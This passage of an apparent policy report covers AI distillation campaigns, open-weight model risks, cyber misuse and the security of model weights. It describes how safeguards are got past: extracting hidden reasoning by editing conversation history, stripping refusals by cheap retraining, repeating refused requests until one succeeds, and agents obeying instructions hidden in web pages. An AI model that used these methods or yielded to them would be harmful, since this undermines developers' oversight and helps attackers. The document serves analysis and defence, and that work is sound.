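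The 16 million exchanges would cost about $0.5 million to $1.4 million. If Claude cost five times as much as V4-Pro, they would cost $2.6 million to $7 million at full price, or $0.3 million to $2.1 million with the grey market's discounts. Even the highest figure is only about 5% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research computing in a year.

Epoch AI estimates that the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek-R1 totaled only 6.4 billion tokens. The February exchanges contained 23 to 63 times as much. CNAS concludes that each company's share would exceed R1's data by orders of magnitude, but the shares were very unequal, with MiniMax accounting for most of the exchanges. DeepSeek's share would have been smaller than R1's fine-tuning set, so on Anthropic's figures its use of Claude was modest. DeepSeek may have taken more from OpenAI, whose disclosures include no comparable count.

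Training on the data is cheap too. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter the model uses. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, so one pass over 150 billion to 400 billion tokens would take about 3 × 10²² to 9 × 10²² operations. At the chip speed and $2 rent used earlier for R1, that would cost roughly $75,000 to $200,000. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, repeats Anthropic's argument that export controls can limit large-scale distillation because it needs substantial computing power. For a model of R1's size, the controls would do little to prevent the imitation itself, but much more to limit the pre-training before it and the reinforcement learning after it.

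### How much the student learns

DeepSeek provided a useful test of this method when it trained several smaller models on R1's outputs. Epoch AI compared these models, all from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with R1 on three benchmarks. AIME is a difficult American school mathematics competition, MATH is a broader set of competition problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
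|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student comes close to R1, especially in mathematics. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, so the student is much smaller compared with R1 than it appears in the table. The smallest student still does well on MATH, but its GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

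Epoch AI also compared how much computing power distilled and ordinary models needed to reach the same scores. Distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute on GPQA and at least a hundred times less on MATH. That difference suggests a single benchmark is a poor guide to how much compute distillation saves. Two broader examples suggest smaller savings. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3, which used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people preferred the full model's answers only about 56% of the time.

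Epoch AI guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation lets a follower get close to broad frontier performance with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The figures from Ho and colleagues can be used to estimate how much this would shorten the follower's delay. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would normally be eight months behind. If distillation cut the compute it needed to a third, the delay would fall to about four and a half months. If distillation cut it to a fifth, the delay would fall to two and a half months.

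These figures are optimistic for the follower. A student model can do well on the benchmarks its data covered and worse elsewhere, and OpenAI's small models often do badly on tests that depend on remembering many facts. The follower also needs a strong base model to train, and it can distil only the models that the leader sells access to. By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Claude Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public.

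Nobody has directly measured the benefit of distillation to Chinese companies because, CNAS explains, a proper experiment would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark results are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in mathematics and coding than in abstract puzzles, but that could be because those skills are easier to distil or because Chinese companies concentrate on skills that customers pay for.

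CNAS also argues that well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market would not keep distilling if the benefit did not justify the expense. This is reasonable, but it proves little about the size of the benefit. If the data cost about a million dollars, even a modest improvement would be worth the money.

### Whether distillation is the "critical core"

The US agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A US official similarly told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

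Toner took a similar position before the Senate, saying that Chinese companies clearly benefit from distillation but that it is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they can follow so quickly. Distillation speeds up or replaces parts of training, mostly the creation of data, but cannot copy a whole model.

The technical argument against the agencies' claim is that a follower cut off from American models could still use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its own attempts. Distilled examples give a model a good start on reasoning, but the largest gains usually come afterwards, from this practice. DeepSeek showed with an experimental version of R1 that a base model could learn to reason this way without any worked examples, though less efficiently. The argument is strongest in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers,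 and weaker for open-ended work, where the follower may need an American model to grade them.

Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected and visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, sees distillation as a quick fix for a shortage of data. American developers can buy expert-written examples from companies such as Scale AI and Mercor. China has no comparable industry, and one laboratory told Xu's group that the Chinese suppliers it had tried were poor. CNAS takes the same shortage as a sign that Chinese developers depend on distillation. Xu thinks China could fill the gap fairly easily, because supplying data is a low-margin business with few barriers to entry. He expects losing access to American models would be a temporary setback.

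Xu also argued that independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot need distillation more than laboratories inside large technology companies, which have plenty of their own data. He noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the large companies. Anthropic then accused Alibaba of the biggest distillation campaign so far, and later named Xiaomi. Alibaba may still need distillation less than MiniMax does, but if the allegation is true, it used distillation despite having its own data.

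The agencies' evidence also has problems with dates. They say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve came out later, including Claude 3.7 (February 2025), Grok 4 (July) and GPT-5 (August). Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, which is also after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, since DeepSeek updated both during 2025. But only the earlier models on the list, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, could have contributed to the original versions that alarmed investors in January.

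The Kimi K3 case is more plausible, but its timing also limits how much Moonshot could have gained. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which came out only 37 days before K3, well short of the three months that Epoch AI allows for a training run. US export controls kept customers off Fable for part of that time, and Anthropic began restoring access only after 30 June. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers to improve K3 in the last weeks of post-training, but must have built most of the model without them. The agencies also list OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b among the models whose outputs Moonshot used, although OpenAI published it for anyone to use.

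These errors do not show that the campaigns were unimportant, and the agencies may have evidence they did not publish. But the published evidence supports only the weaker claim that distillation is a cheap and useful supplement, and probably matters most to companies with little data of their own.

Better evidence began to appear in November 2026, after American companies had made distillation harder. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of these defences, according to a source quoted by Reuters in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The company then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but new American limits on overseas computing threatened to delay it further. If the source is right, losing distilled data helped delay one large model by a month or two. Z.ai also released a smaller model,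 GLM-5.4, in November. So far this looks more like Xu's temporary setback than the loss of a critical core, though a longer cut-off could do more harm.

### Technical defences

Developers look for distillation by checking prompts, account identities, where requests come from and patterns of use over time. A network of accounts that sends similar questions around the clock stands out. But resellers mix this traffic with ordinary requests and replace banned accounts within hours. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

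Anthropic greatly strengthened its defences in the second half of 2026. Newer accounts can no longer edit a conversation's history to extract hidden reasoning, and an automated filter blocks other attempts. Customers who keep trying face tighter limits and must pay for the blocked requests. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated from early evidence that these measures had reduced the amount of data harvested by around 90% to 99%.

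Even a 99% fall in the data a follower collects may leave it with enough to be useful. Applied to the volume disclosed in February, that fall would still leave 1.5 billion to 4 billion tokens, and a 90% fall would leave 15 billion to 40 billion. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion. The remaining data may also be worse, since Anthropic's defences aim mainly at reasoning traces. Anthropic's own test suggests that followers who have to use summaries instead would lose some performance but still get a good result, as the student model's score fell from 80.4% to 71.8%.

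The defences also cost Anthropic money. 许 reports that Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. The filter wrongly blocks fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand, but Anthropic has so many customers that this can still affect many people. Toner warned in April that measures that make distillation harder can also make a product less attractive to honest customers.

The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful for training. Distillers may not notice the change, and so may not switch accounts. But a customer wrongly suspected of distilling would also get worse answers without knowing it, which could be serious in medicine or engineering. The agencies also report that Chinese companies already test the quality of the answers they collect in order to detect such countermeasures.

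When a distillation campaign uses several American companies' models, each developer sees only part of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore began sharing information in April through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Privacy promises and the law still limit what they can tell one another. CNAS notes that cloud companies have less reason to help, because they profit from selling many developers' models. If one company defends its models well, distillers may move to another with weaker defences.

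### Laws and sanctions

Distillation is not itself illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, but a company would normally have to sue for breach of contract, and a judgment would be hard to enforce in China. Prosecutors might have a stronger case over fake identities and stolen payment details. A trade-secret claim is less certain, because a court would have to accept that answers a company sells to the public can together count as a secret.

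The main proposal in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), would require the government to identify and punish foreign companies that extract American models' capabilities without permission. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) summarises the objections of critics, who say the bill relies too heavily on terms of service, which companies write and can change as they like. They also worry that the government could put a company on a public list of offenders based largely on claims by its American competitors. They would limit the law to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and require a public summary of the evidence. This definition seems better because it covers the conduct Anthropic describes but not ordinary research.

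In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress in mid-November to pass the bill. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that a newer bipartisan bill would have the government write guidance on defending against distillation.

The administration could act without a new law by putting companies on the Entity List, which restricts their purchases of American technology. Uren reports that the administration had planned to add more than 100 Chinese companies in June, including DeepSeek, but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. By mid-October, it had still listed no company for distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Hansen was still calling for such listings a month later. The November limits on overseas computing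 affect the same companies, but they control access to chips and do not punish distillation.

Just Security recommends starting with the Entity List and moving to financial sanctions only if the companies continue. It accepts that China could retaliate by restricting exports of the rare-earth minerals that American industry needs. Z.ai's case also suggests that a listing alone may not achieve much. The US government put the company on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces. The US agencies say that by mid-2026 Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5.

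## Open-weight models that anyone can download

An open-weight release gives a rival the whole trained model, whereas distillation gives it only some of the model's answers. The developer publishes the model's weights, and anyone can download them for free without opening an account. A government that does so pays only to run the model. The developer has no account to suspend and cannot recall the copies.

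A rival that downloads an open-weight model still does not get everything the developer has. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi, from open-source ones, whose developers also release the training data and code. With only the weights, a rival can run and change a model but cannot repeat the training that produced it. To get a better one, it has to wait for the next release or learn to train its own.

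### What a recipient can do with the weights

The simplest use is to run the model privately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts this as a benefit because no data goes back to the developer. Armed forces value privacy as much as businesses do. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes a Chinese military project that specified models from four Chinese developers, to be run on a network with no internet connection. Another country's military could use the same models in the same way without the developers knowing.

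A recipient can also retrain the model for a particular task by continuing its training from the published weights with the recipient's own examples, which costs far less than starting again. Airbnb customised one of Alibaba's Qwen models this way, and the model now summarises about 250,000 customer-support cases and calls a day. By March 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, according to *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China (Luong, 2026).

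Retraining can remove a model's refusals too. Late in training, developers adjust the weights to make the model decline harmful requests, and anyone who has the weights can undo this. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites a US congressional report in which testers cut the refusal rate of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. Z.ai spent about 50,000 times that amount on research computing in the year that Denain and Wu measured.

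Many users need no retraining at all. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks in AISI's hacking tests, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. If a model refuses a request with probability r, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − rᵏ

If a model refused a request 95% of the time and each attempt were independent, a user would have a 51% chance of getting an answer within 14 attempts and a 90% chance within 45. Real refusals are not independent, so the user may also have to reword the request. A company running a closed model could notice the repeated attempts and close the account, but nobody monitors a downloaded copy.

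Anthropic tested GLM-5.3's safeguards more thoroughly. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells closed models. But AISI, which has no such interest, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models.

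Finally, an open model is a better teacher for distillation than a closed one. Anyone with the weights can see the full output probabilities and the reasoning, which closed developers usually hide, without using fake accounts or resellers. The student can also be an open model, as when DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's answers.

### The strongest open models are Chinese

The open-weight models that first spread AI capability came mainly from the United States. Lambert's timeline of important releases begins with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023, and every entry before DeepSeek V2 in May 2024 is from Meta or the French company Mistral. The last American entry is OpenAI's gpt-oss in August 2025. All four entries for 2026 are Chinese: GLM-5, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

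These models have improved quickly at hacking, the dangerous skill that testers have measured best. An evaluation described in Lawfare found that Moonshot's Kimi 2.5, released in January 2026, was competitive with leading American models on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting new flaws. By August that weakness had largely gone. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Z.ai's model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If both models had the same number of attempts, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. In April, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

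Russia, Iran and North Korea have no developer close to the frontier, but they and criminals can download GLM-5.3 as easily as an American company can. In a forecast of AI's effect on hacking up to 2027, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected only highly capable states to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations. It said most other groups would almost certainly use or adapt commercial and open models. Such groups may gain much more from a model about four months behind the best closed ones than China or the United States would, since those two countries can train their own.

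### What the House committees found

*Beijing's AI Playbook* found that Chinese open-weight models are also already common in the American economy, mostly because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best closed models. The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China published the joint report on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation by their committees. The highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in an independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones.

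The committees studied three companies. Airbnb uses Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, sold Composer 2 under its own name. The public learned that Composer 2 was built on a Moonshot model only when an independent developer identified it. The delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

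Such use is hard to trace. Airbnb and DoorDash paid no Chinese developer, so their use of the models would not appear in trade or sales figures. The committees' best statistic is that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. But that count includes people who only tried a model, and it does not measure how much of the American economy relies on Chinese models.

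The chairmen compare the models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is only partly convincing. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Beijing cannot turn off a model that an American company already has, and IANS reports that the committees themselves believe running models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. A company depends mainly on the next version, because it would fall behind if the free releases stopped.

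The security risks are harder to dismiss. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, a flaw that ordinary tests could easily miss. CNAS (2026) reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models. An outsider could hide such instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, so weak safeguards endanger the company using the model as well as anyone the model might be used against.

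The committees also accuse Chinese developers of building these models partly by distilling American ones. They cite a *Forbes* report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese laboratories. If the report is right, the laboratories can legally buy some of the data they are accused of obtaining through distillation.

The 12 recommendations include:

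- an American programme to build open-weight models
- an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, and a standard for tracing where they came from
- a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, with few exceptions, and in high-risk parts of critical infrastructure
- regular government testing of Chinese models.

These measures would reduce American dependence on China, but they would not stop anyone else from downloading a Chinese model. The American programme could even help rivals, since the Chinese military could download its models too. The military's gain would depend on whether those models were better than the Chinese ones it already had.

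Support for an American alternative goes beyond the two committees. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, covers an earlier stage of the committees' investigation. Chinese experts quoted there saw the investigation as a politically driven attempt to hold back a competitor and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. They are probably right about the costs, because the committees list price among the main reasons for adopting Chinese models.

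### Misuse so far

Attackers have begun to use open models in real operations. On 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. The attackers use software that gives a model hacking tools and lets it plan an attack, try each step and learn from failures. Its makers intended it for security teams testing their own defences. Attackers combine it with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to other models, so open weights are only part of the cause.

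Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that, according to the NCSC, attackers were exploiting known kinds of weakness and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. AI made the work faster, cheaper and more thorough. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen, and defenders can easily detect the current tools because they are noisy.

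Lower cost can still change who gets attacked. AISI had models try to break into a simulated company network, a job it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. One long attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far than the others, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. Attackers might therefore target small organisations that were never worth 20 hours of an expert's time. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the test is only weak evidence of how often an attempt would succeed against a well-protected target.

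The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 found that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models (Lee, 2026, *Dark models*). In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the hacking software that the NCSC says is now attracting the most attention.

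The evidence is weaker in other cases. In July, up to eight AI agents spent four days attacking Taiwan's government, compromising at least 85 accounts and taking more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers used openly available agent software, but Dream, the Israeli firm that investigated, could not tell which model ran it. Lee expects such gaps to become common because Chinese developers, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, do not report criminal use of their models. Even a developer that wanted to report misuse could not see how its models were used on other people's computers.

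Lambert has been one of the main sceptics about the danger of open models. By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Blanco reports that Lambert took this as a reason not to ban open releases. By the end of the month, after a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, Lambert was less certain. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that AI's cyber risks had started to materialise, though he took the efforts to patch the flaws as a sign that the system was working.

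Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment that suggests good security practice may not always be enough. The developers of the Firefox browser publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Users cannot install an update before it arrives, so to protect them, software makers would have to shorten the delay or hide the fixes for longer.

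### Why developers give models away, and signs that they may stop

Publishing weights can help a company that is behind win customers. Luong describes a loop in which a free model attracts users, the users improve and adapt it, and the improvements attract more users. The developer benefits from these improvements without paying for them. Z.ai and MiniMax also had little income to lose at first, whereas Anthropic would risk billions of dollars in sales by publishing Claude's weights.

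Publicity also matters. In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, Lambert (2026) notes that Z.ai released the model in June, shortly after US export restrictions cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He thought Z.ai was eager to benefit from complaints that Anthropic was hostile to open science.

Chinese state policy also favours release. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House committees. They also quote researchers at a state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which would make it hard for users to leave. State funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies,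 a Washington think tank, said that China was using state money to kill off competition because it was weaker at the frontier. State support and ordinary commercial motives both encourage developers to release models, so it is impossible to tell from the releases alone which matters more.

The same motives could lead developers to stop releasing weights once they have enough customers. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Moonshot was briefly the only seller of Kimi K3 because it launched the model before publishing the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed, and no American release has appeared on Lambert's list since gpt-oss. New restrictions would slow the spread of future models, but everyone who has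 already downloaded GLM-5.3 would still have it.

### The argument over openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the basic trade-off in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), before anyone had released a powerful language model. He separately considered openness about code, science, data, safety methods, capabilities and goals. He expected most kinds to be beneficial in the short term, and openness about safety methods and goals to remain so. But he worried that sharing code and science would make the race closer just as developers approached advanced AI. The smaller a developer's lead, the less it can delay for safety without risking being overtaken.

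Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview partly fits this prediction. The company restricted the model to trusted security teams, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Within five months, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities and few safeguards. The delay gave defenders a useful head start, but Anthropic did not control how long it lasted.

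Supporters of open models worry more about a few companies controlling the technology. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers this concern the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more American open models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei favors caution. Both men's positions suit their companies, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

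Dependence on one supplier is a practical problem for other countries. Foreign customers learned from the restrictions on Claude Fable 5 that Washington could cut them off from an American model. It could not cut them off from a model they had already downloaded. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* notes that Mistral's open models let European companies use AI without giving their data to American companies. Outside researchers can also study how an open-weight model works inside, as AISI does for some of its own safety research. Open weights also help defenders who cannot get access to restricted models, which Anthropic accepts is true of GLM-5.3.

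The main reply is that nobody can undo a release. A developer can correct most mistakes it makes with a closed model, but it loses that ability when it publishes the weights.

| What a developer may need to do | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Stop harmful requests | Filter every request | Users can remove any filter |
| Notice misuse | Monitor accounts | No view of private copies |
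| Exclude an attacker | Close the account | No account to close |
| Repair a weak safeguard | Update the model for everyone | Old copies remain in use |
| Withdraw the model | Switch it off | Impossible |

A developer can release a model's weights later but cannot take them back, which is a good reason to wait when the model may have a dangerous new ability. While it waits, researchers, defenders and smaller countries go without the model, and waiting prevents less harm if another developer publishes something equally capable. An American company that released a model weaker than GLM-5.3 at hacking would therefore give attackers little they did not already have. The releases that matter most are the first to make a dangerous ability freely available, and in 2026 the developers who could make them were mostly Chinese.

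## Theft of model weights and research secrets

Published papers, paid access and open releases give a rival only what the leader chooses to share. To get the leader's newest closed model or the unpublished methods behind it, the rival has to steal them.

### What a thief gains

A rival that steals a model's weights does not have to train the model itself. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concentrates on weights because they combine the results of the leader's computing, data and research, and a thief needs little else to use them. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which it may be able to work out from the weights file, and chips to run the model. It can then remove the model's refusals and use it unobserved, as it could with an open-weight model.

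Stolen weights lose value as the leader builds better models. Suppose a follower normally matches each new model after eight months, the delay estimated earlier for a company with a tenth of the leader's compute. One theft then saves it at most eight months, because it would have had an equally good model by then anyway. Free Chinese models reduce the value of theft further. With GLM-5.3 free to download, a stolen model would advance a state's hacking ability by only about four months.

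Research secrets can stay useful for longer than stolen weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that made language models much better at following instructions. A thief that took it before publication could have improved every model it trained afterwards. Such secrets only help a thief that has the chips, data and engineers to train models.

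A rough formula expresses the value of secrets as extra compute. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, and the leader's private methods are t years ahead of the rival's, then stealing all of them multiplies the rival's effective compute by:

gᵗ

With Epoch AI's central estimate of 10 for g, a private lead of three months is worth 1.8 times the compute, and one of nine months is worth 5.6 times. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought secrets could be worth much more, ten to a hundred times the compute, in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. That requires a private lead of one to two years at Epoch AI's rate, or two to four years at the slower rate Aschenbrenner used. He expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, but rivals had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, which fits the lower figures better. OpenAI's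 recent acceleration in pretraining could mean that private leads are growing.

The difference between weights and secrets would matter less if a model could do AI research by itself. Aschenbrenner's worst case is that China steals such a model and uses copies of it to build better ones. With enough chips, China could then keep improving on what it stole.

### Why secrets are harder to guard

A weights file is easier to guard because it is so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. If the hardware limits data leaving the building to one megabyte a second, copying the file out takes at least 23 days, which gives security staff time to notice. A 50-kilobyte description of a training method would take a twentieth of a second at the same speed, and a researcher could also just remember it.

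Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a secret is and how easy it is to protect. The central idea of the Transformer is simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call. Research secrets are also spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. The main defence they recommend is to divide research into compartments, so that fewer people know the whole method.

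Aschenbrenner thinks companies can protect their secrets, because perhaps only dozens of people need the important details of any one breakthrough. He points out that trading firms manage to keep their advantage even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. This is encouraging, but trading firms mainly have to worry about competitors, while AI companies also face intelligence services.

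### RAND's five security levels

RAND drew on interviews with more than 30 experts to define five security levels for model weights. Each level describes the attackers a company's defences should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
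| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Much tighter access to the weights; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; eight layers |

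SL5 also requires supervised access for everyone, extremely reliable suppliers and the same protection as top-secret intelligence. Even then, RAND says only that such a system could plausibly stop most top-priority attacks. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

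### Where the leading companies stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of AI companies' internal models, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which means they should be able to stop criminals and insiders but not a capable state. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because the companies publish few details of their defences.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is meant to protect model weights against "most attackers", including criminal groups, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. It covers state programmes only if they use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic said it expected to need a higher standard to protect against state-level theft, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically.

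Anthropic has since weakened its promise to reach higher security. It had committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time, but in February 2026 it replaced that policy with version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The Centre for the Governance of AI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic now thinks some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. The new policy recommends SL4 to the whole industry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed its recommendation that companies protect themselves against insiders, including the chief executive.

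Anthropic's rivals had promised less. Before the change, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* described Anthropic as the only company that said it wanted to protect its models from states. Google DeepMind planned to go no higher than SL4, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic's argument for waiting is reasonable for a single company, but if every company waits for the others, none will reach SL4.

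### Work towards the top level

The most detailed public plan for SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), its first draft standard, describes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A state might well consider that a good investment. If a theft replaced all of OpenAI's $5 billion of research computing in 2024, a $1 billion operation would break even with a one-in-five chance of success.

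Under the draft, a company would disconnect its research network from the outside world and keep the weights in even more isolated areas within it. The aim is for companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues consider SL5 most important for a company close to automating AI research, and note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. A company could therefore automate AI research before it reaches SL5.

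In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without the government's help. They are also unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance connections between data centres against a state. If these connections can't be secured, a company might be unable to train one model across several sites. Current AI chips also lack some of the necessary protections, and building these into new chips takes years.

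Other efforts are at an early stage. In April 2026 Anthropic said it had launched its planned "moonshot R&D" projects, which look for unconventional ways to reach much higher security. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) describes a bill in Congress, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, that would have the National Security Agency write a security playbook for advanced AI. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has published a proposal for a national sprint towards SL5 (IFP). Even if SL5 works, rivals could distil any model whose answers a company sells.

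### Known cases

No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. The known cases involve research secrets, leaks by people with legitimate access, and unauthorised use of a model.

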